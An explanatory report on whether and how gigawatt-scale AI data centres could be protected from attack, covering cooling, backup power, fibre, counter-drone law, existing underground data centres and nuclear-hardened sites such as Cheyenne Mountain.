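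Seawater cooling is not yet proven at this scale at Sines. When ITdaily visited, the seawater pumps were not connected and ordinary outdoor chillers were cooling the site. According to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*, the site had 33 MW of IT power in July 2026. The chillers will remain as a backup, so the campus will still have some cooling equipment outdoors once it uses seawater.

A 10 MW site needs only a quarter of a cubic metre of water a second, which many rivers and lakes could supply. Fewer could supply a 100 MW site, and a gigawatt site needs the coast, a very large lake or a big river. A gigawatt of heat would warm a river carrying 240 cubic metres a second by 1 °C. The area around Abilene is too dry for this kind of cooling. Water intakes are much smaller than a field of coolers and can lie partly under water, but a site has only a few of them, so each matters more.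 *Waste Heat Disposal*, a chapter of another US Army manual, treats rivers, ponds and shallow aquifers as vulnerable and requires hardened sites to store their own coolant.

### Hotter coolant

Newer chips tolerate warmer liquid, which makes the chillers largely unnecessary. In NVIDIA's Rubin generation, the coolant can enter at 45 °C and leave at about 55 °C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Masanet calculates that a dry cooler can supply liquid at 45 °C when the outside air is no warmer than about 40 °C. During the few hours hotter than that, a site needs chillers or has to slow its chips. Zhang and colleagues found that coolant at 49 °C would let dry coolers work at least 99.5% of the year everywhere they studied except Abu Dhabi, the hottest location, which needed 50 °C. With evaporative cooling, the required temperature fell to 33 °C, or 34 °C in Abu Dhabi.

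Abilene's chips belong to the previous generation, Blackwell. A future campus in the same place could probably do without most of the compressors and the power they consume, but it would still need the radiators and fans. On a 25 °C day the air could warm by 25 °C instead of 15 °C, and a gigawatt would need about 33,000 cubic metres a second. But at 40 °C outside, the air can warm by 15 °C at most, because it cannot leave a cooler hotter than the 55 °C liquid entering it. The requirement then returns to 55,000 cubic metres a second, and designers have to plan for such days. The same proportions hold at 10 MW and 100 MW, where hotter coolant makes a plant cheaper to run but does not much reduce the size of the shafts.

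Chips also draw more power as they get hotter, because more current leaks through them. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, with evaporative cooling and existing chips, total electricity use was lowest with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco, well below what the newest hardware allows. An operator who runs hotter to simplify the outdoor plant may therefore use more electricity. Liquid at 55 °C is warm enough to heat nearby buildings, which would take some load off the coolers in winter, but there would be little demand for the heat in a Texas summer, when the coolers work hardest.

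## Backup power, fibre, security and building time at the Texas campus

The fans and chillers at Abilene run on electricity, so a power cut would stop the cooling as well as the chips. Some new campuses run on gas turbines until their grid connection is ready, and the turbines can stay on site afterwards as backup. Crusoe applied to Texas regulators for ten turbines at Abilene, with a combined capacity of about 360 MW.

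Turbines burn gas straight from a pipeline, so the owner needs no fuel store but depends on one more outside supply. In February 2021 a winter storm froze gas wells and pipeline equipment in Texas just when power stations needed the gas, and millions of homes lost electricity. Diesel stored on site avoids that dependence for as long as the fuel lasts.

### Backing up a gigawatt with diesel

When the grid fails, batteries take over within milliseconds. Diesel generators need about ten seconds to start and can usually carry the whole load within a minute, so operators buy batteries that last only a few minutes. Supplying one gigawatt for five minutes takes 83 megawatt-hours of storage. Two days would take 48,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost nearly $10 billion at an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, so operators use generators for long outages.

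| To supply 1 GW | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 334, before spares | 3 MW each |
| Diesel for two days | 12 million litres | 0.25 litres per kWh |
| Tanker deliveries after that | About 180 a day | 34,000 litres each |
| Air for the engines | About 1,400 m³/s | 28 kg of air per kg of fuel |
| Waste heat from the engines | About 1.5 GW | 40% of the fuel's energy becomes electricity |

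Engines under rock would need fresh air, but far less than coolers do. Two shafts, each ten metres wide, would supply the engines, while the cooling air would need about 70. Gas turbines take in more air for the same output, so they would need about three shafts.

Exhaust is a bigger problem. It leaves the engines at more than 400 °C, has over twice the volume of the intake air, and contains carbon monoxide, so a leaking duct in a closed chamber could kill the staff. It also carries away only about half of the engines' waste heat, and the rest, roughly 0.75 GW, passes into the engines' cooling water and the surrounding air. During an outage, a campus with buried generators would have to remove about three-quarters more heat than usual through its coolers.

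Twelve million litres of diesel would fill about five Olympic swimming pools, and oil companies store far more than that in rock caverns. The greater fire risk is in the engine rooms, where a cracked pipe can spray fuel onto hot metal. Outdoors, firefighters can approach from several sides and the smoke blows away. Underground, designers would have to divide the engines among sealed chambers, each with its own small fuel tank, air supply and fire doors. Cutting off the air to a burning chamber would also stop every engine in it, so with ten engines to a chamber, one fire would shut down 3 per cent of the campus's backup power.

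An owner might reasonably bury only the halls and leave the generators outdoors. The chips would stop only if the grid and the generators both failed, and losing power would not destroy them.

### Why training needs less backup

Training software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and can restart from it. If it saves every half hour, a sudden power cut destroys 15 minutes of work on average. Each idle day costs about $16 million per gigawatt, so losing those 15 minutes costs around $170,000 per gigawatt.

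If diesel backup costs $1 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years, a gigawatt of it costs about $67 million a year. It pays for itself only if it prevents about four days of outages every year, and American electricity customers typically lose power for a few hours a year. This helps explain why Microsoft leaves out generators and batteries for its GPUs where the grid is reliable. A campus that answers users' requests has more reason to pay for backup, because its customers notice an outage at once. Owners can also back up only the pumps, storage and network, which use a small part of the power.

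These calculations assume ordinary grid faults. After an attack on a substation, two days of fuel might run out long before the repair was finished, and the campus would then need a tanker every eight minutes. Large transformers can take years to arrive. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign-policy think tank FPRI, warns that a shortage of copper or transformer steel would slow both civilian and military computing projects.

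### Fibre that surfaces somewhere else

Fibre is much easier to bury than a power plant. A cable with hundreds of fibres is about as thick as a thumb, so it can reach a deep hall through a narrow borehole. The telecoms companies' cables end in a secure room, where technicians connect them to the campus network. A careful operator has at least two of these rooms in different buildings, with cables that arrive by separate routes.

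The operator has less control over the fibre beyond the fence. Light weakens as it travels through glass, so long routes need amplifiers, usually every 80 to 100 kilometres. On land these stand in small huts that need their own electricity. A 300-kilometre route might have three huts, and burying the campus would protect neither the huts nor the exchange point at the far end.

Buying fibre from two companies doesn't guarantee two separate routes. Both may rent fibres in the same cable, or their cables may share a trench beside a motorway. The operator needs maps of the physical routes and a contract that prohibits either company from later moving its traffic onto the other's path.

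Extra fibre routes are still cheap protection, because text needs so little capacity. Ten million people each receiving a kilobyte of text a second would use 80 gigabits a second in total. One pair of fibres with modern equipment can carry more than 20 terabits a second, which is more than 250 times as much. A campus that mainly answers written questions could therefore serve all its users through a single surviving cable. Video and training runs that use several sites at once need far more capacity.

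### What a year's delay costs

Larry Hall, whose Kansas company sells space in converted bunkers, estimates that an underground data centre would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground, and would cost about twice as much (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). The delay could therefore range from a few weeks to well over 18 months. Most of Hall's clients want something smaller than a city block, so the estimate may be too optimistic for a gigawatt campus. Hall also has a commercial interest in making bunkers sound practical.

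OpenAI's revenue and its contract with Oracle give a rough idea of what a year of computing is worth. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 GW of computing in 2025 and annualised revenue of more than $20 billion, or between $10 billion and $11 billion per gigawatt. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle $300 billion for 4.5 GW over about five years, starting in 2027, or about $13 billion per gigawatt each year. OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt has probably changed since 2025, but the Oracle price covers the years ahead.

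If the building is a year late, an owner who has already bought the chips loses nearly all of that revenue. An owner who can postpone the purchase avoids about $6 billion in depreciation, assuming the chips cost $30 billion and last five years, and around half a billion dollars in electricity for a gigawatt campus at $50 per megawatt-hour. This reduces the loss to between $4 billion and $7 billion. Neither estimate includes customers who sign with a competitor in the meantime.

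Digging delays a campus only if it takes longer than the other work needed to open it. A company that has to wait three years for a grid connection could excavate during the wait and lose little time. But developers try to avoid that wait, which is one reason they run new campuses on gas turbines at first.

### New racks every few years

Jones also reports that burial complicates maintenance and expansion. Above ground, a developer can add a building beside the existing ones, as Crusoe is doing for Microsoft next to the Abilene campus. Underground, builders would have to blast or drill close to running computers, or leave enough rock between old and new halls to block the dust and vibration.

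The hardware also has to get in and out. A gigawatt of 140-kilowatt racks means about 7,000 racks, each weighing roughly a tonne and a half. Delivering them through one tunnel, at one rack every 15 minutes, day and night, would take 73 days, and removing the old racks would take just as long. This would be inconvenient but manageable, because staff could do the work in stages while the other halls kept running, and a second tunnel would halve the time.

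A company that buries a campus has to guess what its chips will need ten years later, because pipes and cables would be much harder to replace in a cavern than in a steel-framed shed. NVIDIA has announced racks that use about 600 kilowatts each, so about 1,700 of them would use a gigawatt. With these racks, the part of a campus most worth protecting could shrink to a quarter of its present floor area, but each rack would need four times as much power and cooling.

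### What American operators guard against

John Bekisz, who runs the data-centre practice at the security consultancy Guidepost, told Jones that operators have long worried about car bombs, smuggled explosives and other terrorism. They install fences, vehicle barriers, cameras, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. Some patrol the grounds with drones and autonomous vehicles. Missile protection "has not been the top priority".

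That order of priorities is reasonable for a site in Texas. Intruders and vehicles can reach it any day, and measures against them are fairly cheap. A missile attack would almost certainly mean war with a country that can strike the American interior, and a company could do little about that alone. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that technology companies have strong security operations but no air defences. Domestic political violence is a more immediate concern. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) mentions a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data centre.

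Owners largely decide how much physical security their data centres have, according to Bloomberg Government. Local police would be the first to respond to an attack, but developers don't always involve them in the planning. The Police1 opinion article *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* asks who could authorise emergency access and who would know which services had failed. At Amazon's UAE site, firefighters shut off the power and the generators. Operators could agree with local fire crews beforehand on when to do this and what to leave running.

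### Who may disable a drone

US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a federal crime, and jamming its signals can break communications law. Only certain federal agencies had exemptions until the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended them to trained state and local police. An interim rule setting out the details took effect on 1 July 2026. The table is based on Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

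| Who | May detect and track | May disable or seize |
|---|---|---|
| Justice and Homeland Security agencies | Yes | Yes, to enforce the law, protect the public or stop a credible threat to a protected site |
| Police with the online certificate | Yes | No, even in an emergency |
| Police with the FBI's two-week course | Yes | Yes, against a credible threat |
| The campus's own guards or contractors | With cameras, radar and acoustic sensors; the rule on radio detection is unclear | No |

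Police must normally give the FBI 30 days' notice before an operation in which they might disable drones. For critical infrastructure, they can obtain a standing plan that lasts up to a year, so a sheriff could in principle keep a trained team at a campus. But few departments have trained officers to send. By 1 July the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, and the United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies.

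A team that has to drive to the site would probably arrive too late, because a small drone flying at 15 metres a second covers three kilometres in 200 seconds. Police equipment also works better against light commercial drones than against a Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms and can follow a pre-set route. These rules would not stop the armed forces from defending the country in a war, but the forces would need suitable weapons nearby.

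Even drone detection raises legal questions. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants the government to confirm that private owners may use radio receivers to locate drones. In its formal response to the interim rule, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), the Chamber argues that the present wording could discourage owners from using them. It also wants the FBI to open more training sites.

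A private owner who wants drone flights restricted over a site currently needs a government sponsor, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). In May the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed to let owners of critical sites apply directly, and the rule was still a proposal in October, according to Crenshaw and Roberti's letter. Under the FAA's *Designation* (2026), data centres that carry communications traffic would qualify if their peak traffic reached one terabit a second. A campus that sent out only the 80 gigabits of text in the earlier example would fall far short. It might still qualify under the information technology category, which covers large data centres and exposed fibre, according to Autonomy Global's *BREAKING Rulemaking Watch* (2026). Power plants of at least 500 MW would also qualify, as would substations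 of 345 kilovolts or more on the Texas grid.

A flight restriction would keep law-abiding pilots away and make any remaining drone look more suspicious, but it would not allow the owner to jam or capture one (DroneXL, *FAA Section 2209 NPRM Drops*, 2026). A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April would give that power to trained staff at sites the government considers high-risk. Those sites would have to include nuclear plants and key substations, but Venable's summary of the required sites does not mention data centres. A report that Congress required in the SAFER SKIES Act could also lead to direct powers for private owners, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*.

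On 9 November five federal departments signed an agreement on testing and using counter-drone technology, but they did not publish the text. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) mentions no new powers for private owners, so campus guards who see a hostile drone can still do little more than call the police and move people to safety.

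### Are data centres critical infrastructure?

The American government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Data centres have no sector of their own, though many belong to the communications or information technology sectors. A House subcommittee discussed creating a data-centre sector in April, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for a wider AI sector that would include models, chips and data centres, with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

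Designation as critical infrastructure would give companies access to federal services and resources, according to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. It would not provide air defence. An interviewee in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) complained that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, writes that industry groups were still lobbying for the designation in November and wanted to exchange more information about American citizens with federal law enforcement. This raises a civil-liberties objection, because protesters against data centres could then attract the same attention as saboteurs.

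Think tanks want governments to do more to protect data centres. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, a November article for CSIS, urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings as well as the data. In the October Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin argues that governments and companies can reduce the risk, but that cloud companies in the Gulf cannot reasonably promise customers that attacks will not cause disruption again. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, recommend spreading data centres over more places and treating them as critical infrastructure. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a single federal framework that would update security and remove obstacles to construction. Those two aims could conflict, because each new security requirement adds work that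 builders must finish before a site can open.

### Physical limits and choices

Some equipment has to stay on the surface because engines need air, coolers have to release heat, and long fibre routes need amplifiers. These limits don't apply to the chips, which companies put in ordinary buildings because that is faster and cheaper and because they don't expect a bombing in Texas.

By a rough calculation, burying a one-gigawatt campus would pay for itself if the chance of a successful attack on a surface campus during the life of the chips were more than about one in ten, assuming that burial causes a year's delay costing $4 billion. If the delay cost $13 billion, the chance would have to be more than about one in three. Both figures assume that the attack would destroy $30 billion of chips and another $10 billion of revenue.

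The true threshold is higher, because this leaves out the extra construction cost and the value chips lose as they age, and assumes that burial would save every chip. For a campus in the American interior, even a one-in-ten risk looks far too high. In the Gulf, where Iran has already hit data centres and named others as targets, an owner could not dismiss that risk so easily.

The result depends heavily on the length of the delay. If the builders dug while they waited for power and lost only three months, the threshold would fall to between 3 and 8 per cent, not counting the extra construction cost. They could save even more time by using an existing mine or cavern.

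## Commercial data centres in mines, caverns and bunkers

Companies have used old bunkers for computing since at least 1996, when the Swiss firm Mount10 converted two nuclear shelters at the foot of the Alps, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. Nobody has yet shown that a gigawatt of servers can run underground.

| Site | Capacity now | Planned capacity | Sites of that size needed for 1 GW |
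|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | 0.8 MW | No increase announced | 1,250 |
| Intacture, northern Italy | 0.8 MW | 6 MW | 167 |
| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | 15.5 MW | No increase announced | 65 |
| Lefdal Mine, Norway | 37 MW | 200 MW | 5 |
| A gigawatt AI campus | 1,000 MW | | 1 |

Operators don't always say whether such figures cover only the computers or the whole site. Iron Mountain's figure is how much power the site can supply rather than how much customers use.

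### Lefdal: a fjord beside an empty mine

The mine at Lefdal, on Norway's west coast, produced olivine, a mineral used in metalworking, until 2008. The former foreman and his son then suggested filling the empty chambers with computers, according to DEIF, which supplies the site's power controls. The mine has 120,000 square metres of floor in 75 chambers on six levels. BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025) places the data centre 60 metres below sea level and 700 metres inside the mountain. The 700-metre figure does not measure the thickness of rock overhead, which matters more against a bomb.

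The neighbouring fjord is 500 metres deep and provides water at about 8 °C. Heat exchangers use this water to chill a separate loop of fresh water, which cools the halls. The level now in use has 12 exchangers of 7.5 MW each. At a load of 80 MW, the site would need a little under two cubic metres of seawater a second if the water warmed by 10 °C. The system loses no water to evaporation, and Lefdal guarantees that cooling and other overheads add no more than 15 per cent to the power the computers use. Lefdal already offers liquid cooling for racks of up to 300 kW, twice the density of Microsoft's AI racks.

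Lefdal builds data halls of 10 to 15 MW as separate buildings inside the caverns. Some customers instead use shipping containers, which arrive by truck and take about eight hours to install. Mats Andersson, the chief commercial officer, says in a slide presentation, *Lefdal Mine Data Centers* (2026), that a hall takes 9 to 16 months to build. That is far less than the three years or more that Larry Hall estimated for an underground data centre, because miners had already dug the caverns.

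Andersson also says that building in the mine costs 40 to 50 per cent as much as building above ground, according to Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month*. This is a seller's figure, and even if it is right, the saving is small next to the price of the computers. In a set of slides, Andersson budgets 9 billion kroner (about $900 million) to build a 100 MW AI data centre and 60 billion for the two generations of hardware that its customer would buy over ten years. Halving the building cost would save the equivalent of 7.5 per cent of the hardware bill.

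DEIF describes a backup system of batteries and two 2.5 MW generators. Its account dates from when the site had about 20 MW from the grid, so Lefdal may well have added more backup since. Customers choose how much backup to pay for, and some want none. The local supply had worked 99.97 per cent of the time over ten years, or less than three hours of outages a year on average.

The original reasons to use the Lefdal mine were cheap hydroelectric and wind power, cold water and ready-made space. Protection against attack became more important later. Most data centres leave their transformers outdoors, but when Lefdal enlarged its grid connection in 2023, it put the new ones in separate rock chambers. This was mainly to keep out intruders and drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*.

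Customers choose these sites for mixed reasons. Sigma2, the state company that runs Norway's research supercomputers, compared seven Norwegian data centres on price and technical performance, environmental and social performance, and quality of service. Physical security counted in Lefdal's favour but was not one of the main categories. Sigma2's machine at Lefdal, Olivia, has 304 Nvidia GPUs, while Abilene's designers planned for up to 400,000 (Buntz, 2025, *Stargate’s $500B bet could force data-center and 1.2 GW grid rethink*).

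### Smaller sites in Pennsylvania, Stockholm and Trentino

Iron Mountain, best known for storing other firms' paper records, runs a data centre 67 metres underground in a former limestone mine north of Pittsburgh. Government agencies, banks and healthcare providers use the complex for both archives and servers, according to Iron Mountain's *W. Pennsylvania data center (WPA-1)*. These customers pay for security and long-term storage, and most need little power. Data Center Frontier's *Iron Mountain Lands 2.4 MW Lease at Pa. Underground Data Center* reported one lease in 2021 for 2.4 MW, which would run about 17 of Microsoft's AI racks.

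A lake in the mine cools the servers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers* gives its area as 35 acres, while Iron Mountain's *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* gives 100. Suppose the lake covers 35 acres, averages three metres deep and can warm by 10 °C before it is too warm to cool the servers. It could then absorb the site's full 15.5 MW for about 13 days, but a gigawatt for only about five hours. For continuous use, the lake has to lose heat to the surrounding rock and groundwater as fast as the servers add it, which is plausible at 15 MW but not at a gigawatt.

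Pionen is a Cold War shelter 30 metres under Stockholm, which the Swedish internet provider Bahnhof reopened as a data centre in 2008. Its 140 cabinets can together draw 800 kilowatts, according to SecurityInformed. Six of Microsoft's AI racks would draw more than that. Two diesel engines designed for submarines provide backup power, according to Cisco Press. Bahnhof sends waste heat from its data centres into the district heating network, according to Bahnhof's *Our data centers*, so its coolers have less heat to remove. Pionen's central location also gives customers short fibre routes.

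Bahnhof's builders had to blast out more than 4,000 cubic metres of rock even though the shelter already existed, according to Eaton's *A rock-solid data center, 30 meters below Stockholm*. The builders of Intacture, a new data centre 100 metres down in a working dolomite mine in Trentino, removed 63,000 cubic metres. ServerNews puts that project's cost at €50 million, of which more than €18 million came from Italy's national recovery plan. Its public and private backers want it to be a national centre for research and AI.

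Those volumes work out at 5 cubic metres of rock per kilowatt at Pionen and about 10 at Intacture, if it reaches its planned 6 MW. At the same rates, a gigawatt would require excavating 5 to 10 million cubic metres, two to four times the volume of the Great Pyramid. An AI campus would need less, because each of its racks draws about 25 times as much power as one of Pionen's.

The mine that houses Intacture also stores apples, cheese and sparkling wine, which benefit from its steady 12 °C. Cool rock does little to cool servers, although operators of underground data centres often advertise such temperatures. After a year at 15 °C warmer than the rock behind it, a cavern wall absorbs only about 4 watts per square metre. At that rate, even Intacture's present 800 kilowatts would need about 200,000 square metres of wall.

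### New caverns in Jerusalem and Guizhou

Oracle opened a cloud data centre about 50 metres below Jerusalem in 2021. The company's manager in Israel said at the time that it could withstand a rocket, a missile or a car bomb. Some of its customers want their data to stay in Israel and remain available during an attack. Its purpose is therefore closer than Lefdal's to the reason an AI company in the Gulf might build underground.

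The Chinese internet company Tencent dug tunnels into hills in Guizhou province, where the mountain air helps with cooling. It planned the site for about 300,000 servers. At an assumed 400 watts each, they would draw roughly 120 MW, more than three times what Lefdal has in operation. The servers are for cloud services and storage, so this estimate is weak evidence of whether Tencent could cool dense AI racks there.

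### What "nuclear-proof" leaves out

Underground halls are well protected from storms and have fewer entrances to guard, which makes theft harder. Tens of metres of solid rock should also stop the blast and fragments of a drone or an ordinary bomb from reaching the servers directly.

How well a cavern resists a penetrating bomb depends on the thickness and strength of the rock above it and on the shape of the chamber. Even if the bomb doesn't reach the hall, its shock can travel through the rock, bring down part of the ceiling and break equipment. A nearby nuclear explosion would add a much stronger ground shock, a pressure wave that can enter through air ducts, and an electromagnetic pulse. Military bunkers have special mountings, valves and shielding against these effects, but a limestone mine has them only if somebody installs them.

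Bahnhof's *Our Data Centres* calls Pionen's bunker "nuclear-proof", and Iron Mountain promises "unbeatable protection" from disasters. Bahnhof's *Secure and sustainable data centres in Sweden* describes a planned 6,000-square-metre bunker in Gothenburg as "engineered to withstand extreme demands". None of these phrases comes with a blast pressure, a distance from the explosion or a test standard, so a customer should read them as advertising. Pionen began as a shelter for nuclear war, but a rating for the original shelter would not automatically cover the chambers, cables and cooling that a later owner added.

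Rock weakens an electromagnetic pulse, but metal cables that run in from outside can carry a surge past it, so protection depends on filters and shielding where the cables enter. According to Capacity's article, which mentions neither, Lefdal's mountain gives its hardware complete natural protection from a pulse. DEIF calls the site "Tier III compliant", but as with Vodafone's planned data centre in Ukraine, that rating covers maintenance and not resistance to explosives.

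All these sites also depend on things outside the rock. Lefdal needs the regional grid and water from the fjord. Pionen uses Stockholm's electricity and heating networks. Iron Mountain is unusual in having its cooling lake underground, but it still draws outside electricity from the surface. About a fifth of the Intacture complex is above ground. Every site needs entrances, fibre connections and air for its staff and any engines.

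### Plans for 100 MW and more

Lefdal's expansion is the most advanced recent plan to put more than 100 MW of AI-ready capacity underground. 3i Infrastructure (2026), a London-listed investment company, agreed in March to buy a majority stake. It reported that 37 MW was operating and another 43 MW was contracted and under construction. BeBeez had reported in December 2025 that customers were already using 80 MW. 3i's figures are more credible because it was describing the purchase to its own shareholders. They add up to 80 MW, so BeBeez's figure was probably the planned total for the first phase.

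The second phase would add 120 MW on another level and bring the mine to 200 MW. Lefdal hopes to add a further 200 MW on a third level. At Andersson's price of 90 million kroner per megawatt, the second phase would cost nearly 11 billion kroner, or about €1 billion at recent exchange rates. 3i Infrastructure completed its purchase on 28 August and, with its co-investors, committed up to €38 million more, which is far too little to build either phase. The caverns are suitable, but no one has announced financing on that scale.

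A proposal for a full gigawatt underground is much less advanced. Head Topics' *AI Data Center ใต้ดินไทย*, a Thai article, describes an unnamed American company's concept for 1,000 MW on 30 rai, just under five hectares, with little reliance on public utilities. Methangkorn Charoensuk, a lecturer at King Mongkut's Institute of Technology Ladkrabang in Bangkok, estimated that it would need 1,200 MW in total and about 1.5 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year. A gas power station of that size usually covers more than five hectares by itself, and the site would also need room for coolers. The lecturer said that the company still had to prove its claims about performance, safety and cost through detailed design, testing and operation. According to Fadilpasic's *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground* (2026), the Emirates have also considered burying some data centres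 because of the Iranian attacks.

A surface site in northern Norway may overtake Lefdal. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects 92 MW of IT power there by the end of the year, at a cost of $3.5 billion. Like Lefdal, it will use cheap Norwegian hydropower, but its developers chose to build above ground.

### Geology, cooling, power or demand

Andersson told Capacity that power supply limits Lefdal's size, and the February slides name "powered land" (land that already has enough electricity) as the main hurdle for European data centres. Lefdal has room to expand, since data halls occupy only one of its six levels. If it could fit 200 MW on a level, as it hopes to on the third level it develops, five levels would hold a gigawatt. The fjord could probably cool a gigawatt, but the seawater system would have to be more than ten times its present size.

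Power has not always been the constraint, however. Lefdal's grid connection grew from 20 to 80 MW in April 2023, but almost three years later only 37 MW was operating. For most of that time, Lefdal was short of customers or finished halls, and Capacity's article also mentions setbacks during the pandemic. With the AI boom, customers have now contracted for the whole 80 MW, so the next hall will need more electricity. The local lines can carry 200 MW after reinforcement. The surrounding region offers up to 1 GW of hydro and wind power, and a gigawatt campus would use all of it.

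The smaller sites have different limits on growth. Pionen is short of room, and any expansion would mean more blasting under a city. Iron Mountain advertises almost unlimited space but has 15.5 MW of capacity, probably because its usual customers ask for a few megawatts at most. If they wanted hundreds of megawatts, the cooling available from the lake would become the limit.

Fadilpasic considers air quality the biggest difficulty underground, since a buried site needs expensive ventilation and humidity control. That is less of a problem where water carries most of the heat, as at Lefdal. The article's other objection, that few mines are close to a power source and already have the necessary connections, is more serious for AI campuses. Executives at LightEdge and Bluebird Network, two American companies with data centres in mines, also told Silverlinings that too few mines are suitable for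 the idea to become common.

The main limit on building an AI campus underground is finding enough power in the same place as a large cavity and enough cold water. Most existing underground sites are tiny because demand for them was low, but AI companies would fill a gigawatt site wherever they could get the power soon enough. A developer who secures that much electricity will rarely find an empty mine next to the substation, and without one would have to excavate the entire space.

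## Nuclear-hardened sites: Cheyenne Mountain and Fordow

A developer who has to excavate anyway could build to the standard of a military bunker. A nuclear-hardened site is designed to keep working after a nearby nuclear explosion, which requires much more than a thick roof. The best-documented example is Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which the United States built as a command centre during the Cold War. Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Fordow is an example of a deeply buried site that has been attacked, although the United States used conventional bombs there.

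### What a hardened site has to withstand

A nuclear explosion drives a wave of compressed air outwards. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure, usually in pounds per square inch (psi). About 5 psi destroys most houses. The Department of the Army's 1983 manual divides hardened sites into three grades. The loads in this table are for the bottom of each grade's range.

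| Grade | Overpressure | Load on each square metre | Where the heat goes after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominally hardened | Tens of psi | 7 tonnes | Outside air, through blast-protected ducts |
| Moderately hardened | Hundreds of psi | 70 tonnes | Mostly stored water; some leaves with engine exhaust |
| Superhard | Thousands of psi or more | 700 tonnes | Stored water only |

Blast is only one of the dangers. These are the usual protective measures against each:

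| Danger | What it does | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Overpressure | Crushes walls and rushes in through air ducts | Rock or thick concrete, blast doors, valves that close as the wave arrives |
| Ground shock | Cracks rock and throws equipment about | Rock bolts, buildings on springs, flexible joints in pipes and ducts |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Sends surges along cables and burns out electronics | Steel shielding, with filters and surge arresters where cables enter |
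| Fallout | Carries radioactive dust in with the air | Filters, or closed ventilation |
| Isolation | Cuts off power, cooling air and supplies | Stored energy, water, oxygen and food |

Air openings cause much of the difficulty in hardening a site. In experiments described in the Army manual, diesel engines suffered little damage from several hundred psi when the pressure reached the intake and exhaust at the same time. Cooling towers, radiators and fans are much more fragile. They also need 50 to 100 times as much air as the engines burn, which makes their ducts about ten times harder to protect.

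Fallout is another reason to close the ducts. *UFC 3-410-03FA*, a U.S. Department of Defense manual for ventilation engineers, describes cleaning large amounts of dust and contaminants out of incoming air as extremely difficult and recommends a closed ventilation system wherever possible. People can still carry fallout in on their clothes, so the manual also covers decontamination rooms.

Keeping the staff alive in a sealed site is fairly easy. The Army manual allows three pounds of oxygen per person per day, so 100 technicians would need about 140 kilograms a day. Chemical scrubbers remove the carbon dioxide the technicians breathe out, which is toxic above about 4 per cent. Machines cooled entirely by liquid don't need fresh air, but they need electricity and somewhere to send their heat.

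Even a careful design leaves a lot of uncertainty, which the manual puts at a factor of 10 to 100 for some weapon effects. The manual also lists other ways to survive a nuclear attack, including deception, duplicate sites, dispersal and active defence.

### Cheyenne Mountain

NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, needed an operations centre that could survive a Soviet bomber attack. Work began in June 1961, and the centre started operating in April 1966, according to NORAD's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* (2013). Builders finished it in February 1967. The centre took nearly five years to open, compared with one to 3.6 years for the gigawatt campuses that Epoch AI tracked.

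The Cheyenne Mountain complex lies under about 550 metres of granite. Its 15 buildings stand on 1,319 steel springs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the springs let them move up to 30 centimetres in any direction. About 110,000 bolts, the longest about 11 metres, hold the surrounding rock together. Blast doors more than a metre thick can close off the complex, and the granite and steel shield its electronics from an electromagnetic pulse, as infonews.ca reports.

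Public statements about the strength of the Cheyenne Mountain complex are vague. According to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Cheyenne Mountain Air Force Station (NORAD), Colorado*, the military acknowledges that the complex could not survive a direct hit from one of America's own nuclear missiles. When a reporter asked Steve Rose, the base's deputy director, whether modern warheads had made it vulnerable, Rose replied, "I don't think we would be open if it was." Rose may have meant that the complex can survive a near miss, or that it is useful in many emergencies short of a direct nuclear attack.

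The city of Colorado Springs supplies Cheyenne Mountain's electricity. The complex also has six backup diesel generators of 1,750 kilowatts each, according to *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*, a page from the C&E Museum, a Canadian military museum. Their combined 10.5 MW could run 75 of Microsoft's 140-kilowatt AI racks, with no power left for cooling. A one-gigawatt campus would need about 95 times that capacity.

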